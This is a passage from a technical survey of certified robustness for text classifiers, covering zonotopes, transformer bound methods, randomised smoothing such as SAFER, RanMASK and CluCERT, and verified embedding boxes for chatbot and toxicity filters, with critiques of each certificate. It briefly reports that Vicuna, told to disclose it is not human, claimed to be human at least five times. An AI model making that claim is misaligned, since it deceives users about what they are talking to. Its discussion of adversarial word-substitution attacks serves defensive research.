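If the certified radius for one word is much smaller than for the others, the classifier is probably sensitive to that word. Shi and colleagues checked this on 100 SST sentences in which people had rated each word from very negative (0) to very positive (4). The words with the smallest radii, relative to the lengths of their vectors, were on average 0.57 points from neutral, and the words with the largest radii were only 0.01 points from neutral. Ranking words by the size of the gradient gave 0.47 and 0.40, so it was much worse at finding the unimportant words.

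### Zonotopes

A zonotope records shared uncertainty in a different way. It consists of a centre c and line segments g₁, …, gₖ, called generators, and contains all points

c + e₁g₁ + … + eₖgₖ, with every eᵢ between −1 and 1.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes this as starting at the centre and moving along each generator by any amount in that range. Several coordinates can depend on the same eᵢ, so the zonotope can represent how they vary together. For example, x = 0.5 + 0.5e represents a value between 0 and 1. Then x − x = (0.5 − 0.5) + (0.5 − 0.5)e = 0, while intervals gave [−1, 1].

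A verifier can pass a zonotope through a linear layer exactly by multiplying the centre and each generator by the weights. ReLU is also exact if its input can't change sign. Otherwise the verifier adds a new generator to cover the error. For example, if t = e runs from −1 to 1, ReLU(t) always lies between t/2 and t/2 + 1/2, so the verifier writes it as 0.25 + 0.5e + 0.25e′, where e′ is new. If a later layer computes t − ReLU(t), the zonotope gives −0.25 + 0.5e − 0.25e′, which runs from −1 to 0.5. The true range is −1 to 0, and intervals would give −2 to 1. New generators accumulate with each layer, so verifiers merge or remove some to stay fast. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), zonotopes came from a 2005 method for checking systems that mix software with physical processes, and researchers first applied them to neural networks in 2018.

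Zonotopes can bound products especially well. For example, x(1 − x) never exceeds 0.25 when x is between 0 and 1. Intervals treat the two factors as independent and give an upper limit of 1. Shi and colleagues' upper plane for this product is x, so it also gives 1. A zonotope represents x as 0.5 + 0.5e, so the product is (0.5 + 0.5e)(0.5 − 0.5e) = 0.25 − 0.25e². Since e² lies between 0 and 1, the limits are 0 and 0.25, which are exact. Most products don't give exact limits, because they leave terms such as e₁e₂ that the verifier has to cover with a new generator.

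*Cert-RNN* uses zonotopes to verify recurrent networks. In one of its examples, the review is "amazing movie", where "great" or "outstanding" can replace "amazing", and "film" or "drama" can replace "movie". The verifier encloses the vectors for each position in a region, then calculates all the values the network's hidden state could take.

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) extended zonotopes to transformers with a verifier called DeepT, in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*. An ordinary zonotope has flat sides and can't represent a round ball exactly, so DeepT also allows joint limits such as e₁² + e₂² + … ≤ 1. It has special rules for dot products and the softmax. Bonaert and colleagues also certified long sequences in which any word could change to any of its synonyms. Testing every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. These proofs are more informative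 about text than proofs for a ball of arbitrary radius, because the region is built from the synonyms and certainly contains them.

It is less clear how DeepT compares with linear bounds. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* reports average radii 28 times larger than those of the previous best method. But Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that DeepT certifies no more than Shi and colleagues' backward method, though it is faster. The two claims probably refer to different baselines. Computing bounds forwards through attention hardly affected the radius in Shi and colleagues' small test, but in deeper networks it may reduce the radius a lot compared with working backwards throughout.

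### Transformer bounds in 2026

Huang, Wei and colleagues improved the planes for products. Shi and colleagues' planes have the smallest possible average gap from xy, but so do a second pair and any mixture of the two pairs. For x(1 − x), one upper plane is x and the other is 1 − x. Each allows a maximum of 1, but their average is (x + 1 − x)/2 = 0.5 for every x. A proof depends on the gap at the worst input, not on the average gap, so the best mixture differs from case to case.

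Their verifier chooses the mixtures by gradient descent to raise the final lower bound on the correct class's lead. Every mixture is a valid bound, so the result remains correct even if a poor search makes it looser.

Huang, Wei and colleagues retrained the same kinds of networks that Shi and colleagues used and tested 20 reviews from each dataset. With three layers, the average Euclidean radius for one word rose from 0.130 to 0.142 on Yelp and from 0.271 to 0.279 on SST. The new bounds did better in more than 85% of cases, but the gains were only a few percent. Testing one radius took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 for the older bounds. Finding the largest radius took about 15 tests, or up to 25 minutes for one word position in one review. They did not test larger pretrained models, citing the limits of current techniques and of their hardware.

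Deeper transformers remain hard to certify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) passed a zonotope variant layer by layer through a synthetic four-layer transformer with ε = 0.005. The share of queries it could certify fell to 12.5% at layer 2 and zero at layer 3. Approximating all the earlier layers by a single linear function restored the certificates. However, this method estimates the approximation error from 30 sampled points, and the error could be larger elsewhere, so these certificates are weaker than proofs.

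Six years after the first transformer verifier, most published certified radii still come from networks with about three layers. Certifying a model the size of BERT requires a method that uses only the network's outputs.

### Voting over random synonyms

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier g from any classifier f. To classify a text, g makes many randomly altered copies of it, runs f on each, and returns the class with the most votes. A small change to the text changes the mix of copies only slightly, so it can shift the vote only slightly, whatever f computes. If the winning class leads by more than the possible shift, the change can't alter g's answer, though it could still alter f's.

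Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, made the copies by replacing words at random. Each word x has a list of synonyms that an attacker may use, and a usually larger set Pₓ from which g draws the random replacements. If an attacker changes x to x′, g draws from Pₓ′ instead. Let q be the share of Pₓ that also belongs to Pₓ′, taking the least favourable synonym x′. One can then pair the random draws for the two texts so that this word is the same in both with probability q. The chance that every word is the same is the product of all the q's, and whenever that happens, f gives the same answer. So no class's share of the vote can shift by more than

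1 − q₁q₂…qₙ.

In the worst case, the winner's vote share falls by the full shift and the runner-up's rises by the same amount, so the certificate requires a lead of more than twice the shift. Suppose three words have synonyms and each overlap is 0.9. The shift is at most 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, so the winner has to lead by more than 0.542. With two classes, it needs more than 77.1% of the vote. Ye and colleagues prove that no tighter limit is possible for a method that uses only the vote shares of the top two classes.

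The method works on long texts because many overlaps are exactly 1. If all 239 words of an average IMDB review had overlaps of 0.99, the shift could reach 0.91, and no lead would be large enough. Ye and colleagues link each word to its synonyms, their synonyms, and so on. If the linked group has fewer than K words, every word in it gets the entire group as its random set, so swapping one for another does not affect the copies. For larger groups, the random set is the K words closest to x.

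A larger K increases overlap but makes the copies less sensible. For a CNN on IMDB, raising K from 20 to 100 increased certified accuracy from 65.58% to 81.16%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at about 88%. With K = 1,000, certified accuracy fell to 65.13% and accuracy on unaltered reviews fell to 67.54%.

With BERT as f, certified accuracy on IMDB reached 87.35% when every word could change to any listed synonym. An ordinary BERT was 91% accurate on unaltered reviews and 20.1% accurate under the TextFooler attack. IBP-trained CNNs reached 79.74% certified accuracy with the same lists, so about 1.4 points of the gain come from smoothing a similar network and the rest from being able to use better ones. On Amazon reviews, the method's certified accuracy was only 24.92%, against 14.00% for IBP.

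### Voting over masked copies

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, object that a defender can't know which synonyms an attacker will use. Some attacks generate them with a language model, and others misspell words instead. Their method, RanMASK, needs no synonym lists. It replaces most of the words in each copy of the text with [MASK], the placeholder for hidden words in BERT's training.

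Suppose a text has n words, each copy keeps s of them, and an attacker changes d. Use the same kept positions for the original text and the altered one. If none of the kept positions is among the d changed ones, the two copies are identical, and f gives the same answer to both. There are C(n, s) ways to choose s positions from n, and C(n − d, s) of them avoid every change. The chance of identical copies is therefore

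C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

and each class's share of the vote can shift by at most Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s).

For n = 20 and s = 4, the probability that a sample contains no changed words is 16/20 = 0.80 after one change and (16 × 15)/(20 × 19) = 0.63 after two. Each class's share of the vote can therefore shift by at most 0.20 or 0.37, respectively, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 0.40 or 0.74. With two classes, this means more than 70% of the vote for one change and more than about 87% for two. Three changes can't be certified because they allow a shift of 0.51, which would require a lead above 1. Keeping only two words raises the limit to five changes, but f then has to classify a 20-word text from two words.

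The size of this drawback depends on the task. Zeng and colleagues used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and looked for the largest number of arbitrary word changes they could certify for at least half of the test texts.

| Task | Words hidden | Accuracy on unaltered text | Changes certified for half the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| News topics | 80% | 92.0% | 3 |
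| News topics | 90% | 91.1% | 5 |
| SST | 30% | 92.4% | 1 |
| SST | 80% | 81.4% | 2 |
| SST | 90% | 49.6% | none |

A few random words from an article about football usually reveal its topic. But the sentiment of a sentence may depend on one word, and when 90% of the words are hidden, most of the masked copies don't include it.

The vote uses only a sample of the possible copies, since a 20-word text has 4,845 of them with s = 4 and longer texts have far more. Zeng and colleagues drew 5,000 copies per certificate and used a standard formula to turn the winner's vote count into a lower limit on its true share. This limit is wrong at most 5% of the time. If the winner gets 4,500 of the 5,000 votes, the lower limit is about 0.893.

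### A shortcut in the masking certificates

The figures in the table rely on a tighter limit than Δ. Zeng and colleagues observe that the winning class can only lose votes that it had. If β is the share of votes it gets among copies that keep at least one changed word, its loss is at most βΔ. This bound is correct, but β depends on which words the attacker changes. They estimated β by averaging over randomly chosen positions, found it close to p, the winner's overall share, and used p instead.

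An attacker doesn't choose positions at random. Suppose again that n = 20, s = 4 and d = 2, and that f classifies correctly every copy that keeps at least one of two key words, which is 37% of copies, and 68% of the rest. Its overall share of correct answers is then 0.80. The shortcut gives 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.37, or just over 0.50, so the method certifies two changes. But if the attacker changes those two key words, f may get every copy that contains either word wrong. Only 43% of the votes are then correct, and g's answer flips. With the strict limit, 0.80 − 0.37 = 0.43, the method would not have certified two changes.

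It is hard to know how often this happens. For a 44-word news article with four words kept, certifying five changes requires 83% of the vote with the shortcut and 89% without it, so some of the five-word certificates would probably not hold at the higher threshold. The problem is likely to be worse for sentiment classification, where a few words often decide the label. *MaskPure* (2024), a related defence, uses the same shortcut.

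Voting also protects against attacks in ways unrelated to certificates. Under TextFooler, RanMASK classified news topics with 55.1% accuracy, compared with 15.8% for ordinary RoBERTa. Its accuracy was 42.7% when it added up the copies' scores instead of counting their votes. TextFooler looks for changes that lower the right class's score a little at a time, and a vote count often doesn't move until many copies switch. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this effect, which resembles the vanishing gradients described earlier.

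### Large language models

Since smoothing needs only a classifier's answers, it can also wrap a language model that runs on someone else's servers. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, applied it to ChatGPT-3.5, by then an old model. CluCERT works as follows:

1. A language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and the software keeps a fixed number of them.
2. The software hides a random selection of the remaining words and fills each gap with a similar word, 1,000 times.
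3. It embeds the 1,000 copies, groups them into clusters and discards everything outside the largest cluster.
4. The language model classifies the copies that are left. The certified radius is the largest number of changes for which the winner's lead exceeds 2γΔ, where γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that plays a similar role to β.

CluCERT's average certified radius over 2,000 examples was 1.58 words on SST, 3.51 on news topics and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On the same shortened texts, RanMASK reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. Without its clustering step, CluCERT reached 1.51, 3.38 and 1.05. CluCERT was about 6.8 times faster than an earlier method that uses a language model to fill the gaps.

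These radii are weaker than they look. The proof defines γ as a worst case, but the experiments replace it with the winner's share of the vote, as RanMASK does with β. The proof also requires the copies of the original and altered texts to be identical whenever all the changed words are hidden. This holds with placeholders, but CluCERT fills each gap with a word similar to the one it hid, so if an attacker changes "good" to "dull", the gap may receive "boring" instead of "great". SAFER accounts for this with its overlaps, but CluCERT has no equivalent. The clustering step causes another problem because it filters out some copies, while the theorem covers votes over all of them. Finally, the radius counts changes to the shortened text, but changing one word in the full text could alter which words the first step keeps.

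So 3.51 is better understood as a measure of the answers' stability than as a number of changes that an attacker can't exploit. CluCERT did lower attack success rates in tests on Vicuna, another language model. On news topics, one attack succeeded on 29.8% of texts with CluCERT and 47.1% with RanMASK.

### What each method guarantees

The table compares the methods. "Certain" means apart from rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

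| Method | What it covers | Confidence | Largest model tested | Cost per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds, Huang, Wei and colleagues | All vectors within ε of one or two words | Certain | 3 layers, trained from scratch | Up to 100 seconds per radius, about 15 radii |
| SAFER | Any listed synonyms, at every position | Adjustable, such as 99% | BERT | Many runs of the classifier |
| RanMASK | Any change to d words, if the estimate of β holds | 95% | RoBERTa | 5,000 runs |
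| CluCERT | Any change to d words of the shortened text, under assumptions that may fail | 95% | ChatGPT-3.5 | Up to 1,000 runs, plus ranking the words |

Bounds apply to the network itself, which still classifies a text in a single run, whereas a smoothed classifier needs many runs for every prediction as well as for the certificate. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 copies to predict a label, or 100 to save time. That may be acceptable for a small classifier, but it takes a lot of computation with a large language model.

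Smoothing's main advantage for text is that its proof needs no distance in embedding space. RanMASK counts changed words. SAFER uses GloVe vectors to build its lists, but its proof depends only on how much the lists overlap, so one could write them by hand. Both methods therefore avoid the part of the embedding gap that comes from vectors that correspond to no text.

RanMASK's certificate for two changes covers every pair of word replacements, including ones that change the meaning, such as "terrible" for "good". Zeng and colleagues define an attack as a change that keeps the meaning, but their calculation never uses this condition. For a mathematics problem, a valid certificate for one changed word would guarantee that the answer stays the same when "three apples" becomes "five apples", even though it should change.

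Counting changed words also rules out paraphrases. Even if each copy keeps only one word, changing d of a text's n words can shift the vote by d/n, so masking can never certify changes to half of a text or more. Frias's comparison of reversals and rephrasings suggests that people usually change most of the words when they rephrase something, and often the number of words too. Neither synonym lists nor masks describe the right set of sentences for a chatbot that has to recognise the same question in many wordings, so regions are placed around embeddings of whole sentences instead.

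## Regions around sentence embeddings

A sentence encoder turns "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" into vectors of the same length, although the questions share only the word "a". A region of the embedding space can therefore contain rewordings that change nearly every word, which synonym lists and masks can't describe. Casadio and colleagues tested how well such regions work for two kinds of question that a chatbot has to recognise.

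The first dataset, R-U-A-Robot, has 6,800 English sentences from templates, crowdworkers and older collections. In 2,720 of them the user asks whether the chatbot is human, in 3,400 the user doesn't, and 680 are ambiguous. Casadio and colleagues counted the ambiguous ones as positive, since a chatbot does less harm by disclosing too often that it isn't human than by failing to disclose it. The second dataset has 2,917 questions from Reddit, of which 1,417 are medical. A chatbot should recognise the medical ones so that it can decline to give medical advice.

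When instructed to answer every question about its nature with a fixed sentence, Vicuna did so for only 58% of them and claimed to be human at least five times. Vicuna is an old model, but a classifier trained to recognize such questions caught 91% of them and is small enough for a verifier to handle.

### Verifying the classifier but not the encoder

The system classifies a sentence s by computing N(enc(s)). The encoder, enc, is a version of Sentence-BERT with 22 million parameters, which stay fixed. The classifier, N, takes 30 numbers per sentence, passes them to 128 ReLU units and outputs two scores, so it has only 4,226 parameters. It was about 94% accurate on unseen sentences from each dataset.

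The verifier analyzes only N, but the encoder always gives the same vector for the same sentence. Every sentence with a vector in a verified region therefore gets the proved label, however complicated the encoder is.

Verifying the encoder as well would be much harder. Casadio and colleagues estimate that the best verifiers can handle networks with tens of millions of parameters, while BERT has about 110 million and current language models have billions.

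### From one question to a box

Casadio and colleagues illustrate the construction with the question "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" Software makes six rewordings of it, one for each type of word-level edit:

- Deletion: "Can u tell if you are a chatbot?"
- Repetition: "Can can u tell me if you are a chatbot?"
- Negation: "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?"
- Singular or plural verb: "Can u tell me if you is a chatbot?"
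- Word order: "Can u tell me if you are chatbot a?"
- Tense: "Can u tell me if you were a chatbot?"

The encoder turns the original and its six rewordings into seven vectors, which form the rows of a 7 × 30 matrix X. The smallest and largest values in each column are the limits of the box in that dimension.

A box around data that run diagonally contains a lot of empty space, so Casadio and colleagues rotate the data first. For example, the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 3) span 0 to 4 in both coordinates, so their box has an area of 16. After a 45° rotation, the box measures 4.24 by 1.41 and has an area of 6.

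Singular value decomposition finds the rotation by writing X as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the data extend along them. Multiplying X by V turns these directions into the coordinate axes. The new box is usually smaller, though not always the smallest possible. Rotation preserves distances, and a network can use the rotated vectors just as well.

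The rotation must have been fitted to many sentences at once. Seven vectors span at most seven of the 30 dimensions, so if the rotation were fitted to them alone, the box would have no width in the other 23 and therefore no volume. But the boxes in the experiments had an average volume of 1.28 × 10⁻³⁰, which corresponds to a typical width of 0.1 in each coordinate.

Casadio and colleagues made one box for each positive sentence. They report 3,400 boxes for the robot questions and 989 for the medical ones. However, their total volume for the robot boxes is 2,890 times the average, so they probably used only the training part of that dataset.

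### Why a box and not a tighter shape

The convex hull of the seven vectors would fit them more tightly, but it takes far more computation. With p points in m dimensions, the computation needed to construct a hull grows as O(p^(m/2)), compared with O(mp) for a zonotope and O(m) for a box. For p = 7 and m = 30, these expressions give 7¹⁵, or about 4.7 × 10¹², for the hull, 210 for the zonotope and 30 for the box. These are growth rates, not step counts, and finding the limits of the box requires reading all 210 entries of X. A box still takes little computation, and every verifier accepts one, while few accept zonotopes.

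Casadio and colleagues call the hull the ideal shape and reject it only because it requires too much computation. This objection is weaker than the figure of 7¹⁵ suggests, because that figure is the worst case for finding all the flat faces of a hull, and a verifier could avoid finding them. Every point of the hull is a weighted average λ₀x₀ + … + λ₆x₆ of the seven vectors, so one could add a linear layer in front of N to compute this average, then verify N over all permitted values of λ₀, …, λ₆.

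The better reason to avoid the hull is that it would contain almost no new sentences. Three points in a room define a flat triangle, and a fourth point chosen at random almost never lies exactly on it. Similarly, seven points in 30 dimensions define a figure with at most six dimensions, so a new rewording would almost certainly fall outside it, if only by a tiny distance. The extra space in a box makes it harder to verify but also lets it contain sentences other than those used to build it.

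### Easy to prove or likely to contain new sentences

Casadio and colleagues measured verifiability, the percentage of regions on which a verifier proves the required answer. They also measured generalisability, the percentage of a test set of similar sentences whose embeddings fall inside the regions. The test set was meant to be unseen and had 144,500 rewordings of robot questions and 11,209 of medical ones.

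They compared the boxes with two sizes of cube around each positive sentence, and with a single large box around all the positive sentences. To keep negative sentences out of the large box, they took each one inside it in turn and moved one side of the box just far enough to exclude it, choosing the side whose move removed the fewest positive sentences.

For the medical questions, the rewordings came from Polyjuice, a program based on the language model GPT-2 that generates altered versions of a sentence. The table gives results for an ordinarily trained N, with ERAN and Marabou as the verifiers. A dash means no result.

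| Regions | Robot: proved by ERAN | Robot: proved by Marabou | Robot: rewordings inside | Medical: proved by ERAN | Medical: proved by Marabou | Medical: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | – | 1.95% | 97.86% | – | 0.09% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Boxes from word edits | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% | – | – | – |
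| Boxes from Polyjuice | – | – | – | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |
| One large box | 0.00% | – | 50.91% | 0.00% | – | 37.13% |

(The paper's text gives up to 48% generalisability for the larger cubes, but its table gives 38.47%.)

The small cubes are easy to verify but contain almost no rewordings. On the medical data, they held 10 of the 11,209 rewordings, so the proofs add little to running the classifier on the original sentences. The large box contains more rewordings but is hard to verify. Splitting the positive sentences into 50 to 250 clusters, with a box around each, didn't solve this, because ERAN verified at most 1.33% of these boxes on the robot data and 4.08% on the medical data.

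The boxes from word edits have about the same volume as the larger cubes, so comparing the two isolates the effect of shape. On the robot data, Marabou verified 11.69% of the boxes and 1.79% of the cubes, and the boxes also contained more rewordings. On the medical data, the Polyjuice boxes were much easier to verify than the cubes, even though the boxes' average volume was 200 times larger. But they contained almost the same share of rewordings, so the better shape helped only with verification.

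The 47.67% of rewordings that fell inside word-edit boxes include those in unproved boxes, and even Marabou proved only 11.69% of the boxes. If the proved boxes held a proportional share of the rewordings, only about 5.6% of all rewordings would have had a guarantee.

### Training on the boxes

Most of these networks needed different training before a verifier could prove much about them. Casadio and colleagues tried data augmentation, which adds the rewordings to the training set as further positive examples. They also tried adversarial training, which uses projected gradient descent to search each box for the vector that N handles worst, and then trains N to classify that vector correctly.

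The search described earlier used the same step size in every coordinate. This works in a cube but not in a box whose widths vary, so they gave each coordinate its own step size:

xₜ₊₁ = Π_S(xₜ + γ ⊙ sign(∇L(xₜ))).

Here γ is a list of 30 step sizes, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and Π_S returns the result to the box. Only the sign of each derivative matters, so γ alone sets the distance moved.

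For example, suppose a box is 0.2 wide in one coordinate and 0.01 wide in another. With a step of 0.05 in both, the search jumps from one side of the narrow coordinate to the other and never tests the values in between. With a step of 0.001 in both, it needs 200 steps to cross the wide coordinate. With a step of 0.05 in the wide coordinate and 0.0025 in the narrow one, it can cross both in four steps.

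The table gives the share of boxes that Marabou verified after each kind of training. "Matching" means the type of rewording used to build the boxes in that column.

| Training | Robot, word-edit boxes | Medical, Polyjuice boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.69% | 61.57% |
| Character edits added to the data | 13.90% | 49.65% |
| Matching rewordings added to the data | 11.30% | 38.22% |
| Search in cubes, ε = 0.05 | 41.93% | 66.22% |
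| Search in boxes from character edits | 41.93% | 76.58% |
| Search in matching boxes | 45.12% | 82.24% |

Augmentation trains N on about seven points per box. A proof has to cover the whole box, including its 2³⁰ (about a billion) corners, none of which need be close to a sentence. The search finds vectors that N gets wrong in the parts of the box that contain no sentences, and training on them removes the counterexamples that would have prevented the proof.

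Augmentation made the medical boxes harder to verify, possibly because N fitted the individual sentences too closely. A boundary that bends around individual sentences can easily cut through the boxes between them. With word edits added, N's accuracy on the robot training data rose from 93.87% to 98.57%, while its accuracy on unseen sentences rose by only a point.

Casadio and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that knowledge of the rewordings plays the key role in this training. On the robot data, plain cubes gave 30 of the 33 points of improvement, so training on regions of roughly the right size mattered most. On the medical data, matching boxes gave 20.7 points and cubes only 4.7. But when ERAN checked the same Polyjuice boxes, the cube-trained network did slightly better, with 59.76% against 57.36%.

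Verifiability is also a weak measure of training because Casadio and colleagues only built boxes for the positive class, so a network that called every sentence positive would be verified on every box. Accuracy on negative sentences limits how far a network can go this way, but there are signs of a shift toward answering "positive". In a later experiment on the robot data, with boxes from a wider mix of rewordings, adversarial training raised the share of positive sentences that N caught from 91.29% to 98.63%, while the share of its positive answers that were correct fell from 95.68% to 84.97%. That may be a good trade-off for a filter that must not miss a question, but some of the extra proofs probably come from N answering "positive" more often.

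### How much depends on the verifier

ERAN and Marabou gave very different results on the same boxes, so Casadio and colleagues also compared several verifiers on their best case, the medical network trained and checked on the same Polyjuice boxes.

| Verifier | Shape | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | Box | 88.41% |
| Marabou | Box | 82.24% |
| ERAN | Box | 57.36% |
| CORA | Zonotope | 55.73% |
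| CORA | Box | 29.10% |

ERAN and CORA are incomplete verifiers that rely on bounds alone. Marabou and αβ-CROWN can go further by splitting the problem into cases. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so fixing the sign of its input removes the approximation. In the previous section's example, t − ReLU(t) with t between −1 and 1, intervals gave bounds of −2 and 1, and a zonotope gave −1 and 0.5. With the cases split, the difference is exactly 0 when t ≥ 0 and lies between −1 and 0 when t < 0, so the combined bounds of −1 and 0 are exact.

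The drawback is the number of cases, since N has 128 ReLUs and therefore, in principle, up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of signs. In a small box, most of the inputs to these ReLUs never change sign, and a good verifier splits only those that affect the result. This approach, called branch and bound, is practical for a network with a few thousand weights, which is an important advantage of leaving the encoder out.

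Marabou and αβ-CROWN are both complete, so they should agree given enough time, and the six-point difference between them probably comes from time limits. The 31-point difference between ERAN and αβ-CROWN also comes from the verifiers, not the classifier, because a box that αβ-CROWN proves robust is robust whether or not ERAN can prove it. These figures contradict Casadio and colleagues' ranking of Marabou above αβ-CROWN elsewhere in the paper.

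CORA verified nearly twice as many zonotopes as boxes, which suggests that a tighter shape would help. The complete verifiers don't accept zonotopes, so nobody could test whether the tighter shape would help them as much.

### How new were the test sentences?

Generalisability is only meaningful if the test rewordings differ from the ones used to build the boxes. In the robot experiment, both sets of rewordings came from the same positive sentences. The test used 11 types of edit, six of which were also used to build the word-edit boxes.

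Some edits involve little randomness. For example, "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" has few verbs to put into the past tense, so applying that edit again will often produce the same rewording. Any rewording used to build a box is inside it by definition. The 144,500 test rewordings are exactly 50 for each of 2,890 sentences, which suggests that nobody removed duplicates. If six of every 50 were copies of the rewordings used to build the box, they alone would contribute 12 points to the 47.67%, which could explain most of the nine-point lead over the cubes.

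The cubes were built from only the original sentences, so they don't have this advantage. Their 38.47% is a fairer estimate of how often sentences with typing errors or small word edits land close to the original. It doesn't cover free paraphrases, because the robot test set contained none.

The problem is worse in the later experiment, where each box was built from up to five character edits, six word edits and five Vicuna rephrasings. After adversarial training, Marabou verified 70.61% of the medical boxes, and those boxes contained 70.05% of the test rewordings. For the robot questions, it verified 15.92% of the boxes, which contained 19.00% of the test rewordings. Casadio and colleagues regard such results as a sign that verification generalises well.

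But the test set seems to be the set that built the boxes. It had 44,013 robot rewordings and 15,530 medical ones. The numbers of rewordings generated for the boxes were:

- Robot: 14,450 character edits, 17,340 word edits and 12,223 Vicuna rephrasings, or 44,013 in total.
- Medical: 4,945 character edits, 5,934 word edits and 4,651 Vicuna rephrasings, or 15,530 in total.

Vicuna often returned fewer than five usable rephrasings, so a new run would be unlikely to produce exactly the same totals. If the two sets are the same, every rephrasing lies in its own box, and the share of rephrasings inside verified boxes must be close to the share of boxes verified. The 70.05% would then be no evidence about unseen sentences.

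A better test would be to embed the positive questions that Casadio and colleagues set aside for measuring accuracy and count how many fall inside a verified box. They don't report that number.

### Will the next rewording land inside?

Even a high score on a fair test would apply only to the sentences in that test. The proof does not cover where the encoder will put a new rewording, and a vector is inside a box only if it falls within all 30 pairs of limits.

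To fall inside a box, a new rewording must lie within the limits in every coordinate, which is demanding. Suppose someone draws n + 1 rewordings at random from the same source and builds a box around the vectors of the first n. In any single coordinate, the last value is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values, so it falls outside the limits with probability 2/(n + 1). For n = 7, that is 25%. If all 30 coordinates were independent, the chance of falling inside the box would be 0.75³⁰, or about 0.02%. The true figure is higher because real coordinates vary together and many robot questions are so alike that a rewording of one can fall inside another's box.

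Adding up the 30 risks shows, without assuming independence, that the new rewording falls outside the box with probability at most 60/(n + 1). With seven vectors this limit exceeds 1 and is uninformative, but with 1,199 it is 5%. Generating far more rewordings could therefore give a statistical guarantee about new ones, but the box would grow and become harder to verify. The guarantee would also hold only for rewordings from the same source, and people who talk to a chatbot don't phrase their questions as Vicuna does.

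A developer can easily check whether a given sentence is in a box by running the encoder and comparing 30 numbers with their limits. But once the encoder has run, running N takes almost no extra computation and gives the answer directly. Casadio and colleagues propose placing N and the verified boxes in front of a language model, so that a question caught by either one goes to a rule-based system. However, N already labels every vector in a verified box positive, so the boxes can't catch anything that N misses. The proofs are useful before release, when a developer wants to know how N will treat questions that nobody has typed yet. For that purpose, the boxes need to contain such questions.

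### Later work on the same boxes

The boxes have since appeared in several other projects, at least two of which involved some of the same researchers. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) credits Casadio and colleagues as the first to argue for using the boxes systematically in both training and verification, and extends the idea to boxes that don't belong to any particular input. In 2024, Casadio and colleagues contributed safeNLP, a benchmark made with their method, to an annual contest between verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describe it as a set of boxes in 30 dimensions, each built from the rewordings of one positive sentence.

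In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers to detect toxic messages, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and applied rotated boxes to them. The boxes lie in the space of the last vector that each network computes before its final score. A single linear step turns this vector into the score, and the function σ turns the score into a probability. Interval bounds are exact for a single linear step, so one pass through the coordinates is enough to find the lowest score in a box, without a verifier.

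Kezins and colleagues built boxes around up to 10,000 toxic messages, using either one box for all of them or several for clusters. Every configuration failed verification for all three classifiers, which they describe as proof of safety holes. This claim is too strong because they can't turn the failing vectors back into text. Over a convex hull, a linear score is lowest at one of the original points. If a classifier with such a score labels every message correctly, all the failing vectors therefore lie outside the messages' hull, in parts of the box that may correspond to no text.

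In high-dimensional spaces, such failures are almost inevitable. Suppose a box has 768 coordinates, and each can raise or lower the score by up to 0.1. The worst corner lowers the score by 76.8, while a random point in the box typically changes it by only about 1.6. With 30 coordinates, the worst corner would lower it by 3. This is one reason short embeddings are easier to verify, apart from the shorter running time.

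They also fitted Gaussian distributions to the vectors of the toxic messages and calculated the probability that a vector drawn from such a distribution would score above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, they reported coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures describe the fitted distributions, so they apply to real messages only if the fit is good.

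Kezins and colleagues built the boxes from 9,900 toxic messages, then tested them on another 100 toxic messages and 100 harmless ones. For Llama, a single box contained only 23% of the unseen toxic messages, and using several smaller boxes raised this to at most 28%. For GPT-2, a single box contained 83% of the unseen toxic messages, but also a large share of the harmless ones.

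## When a verified region contains sentences with the wrong meaning

A box that contains both harmless and toxic messages is a bad specification, but a proof about it can still be correct. The proof only establishes that the classifier N gives the same answer throughout the box, not that this answer is right for every sentence in it.

For example, one region might contain both "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and Vicuna's rewording, "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about identity. If N correctly classified them differently, it would fail verification on that region, and adversarial training there would push it towards the wrong answer.

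### Bad rewordings and bad encoders

Casadio and colleagues trace such cases to the assumptions that the rewording software preserves meaning and that the encoder places only sentences with similar meanings close together.

In the Vicuna example, the error comes from the rewording. If software builds a box around all the rewordings of a question, the box contains Vicuna's sentence wherever the encoder puts it. Even a perfect encoder wouldn't prevent this, because it would place the question and Vicuna's sentence far apart. The box would then have to be large enough to include both, along with whatever lies between them.

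The encoder can also cause the problem on its own. Even a box built from flawless rewordings can contain the vector of a user's sentence that has a different meaning. This is a realistic risk because encoders often place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase.

The two causes need different remedies. A person can read the rewordings and delete the bad ones before building the box. Encoder errors can only be estimated from a sample, because nobody can read every sentence that might later fall inside the box.

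### Why the harm depends on the class

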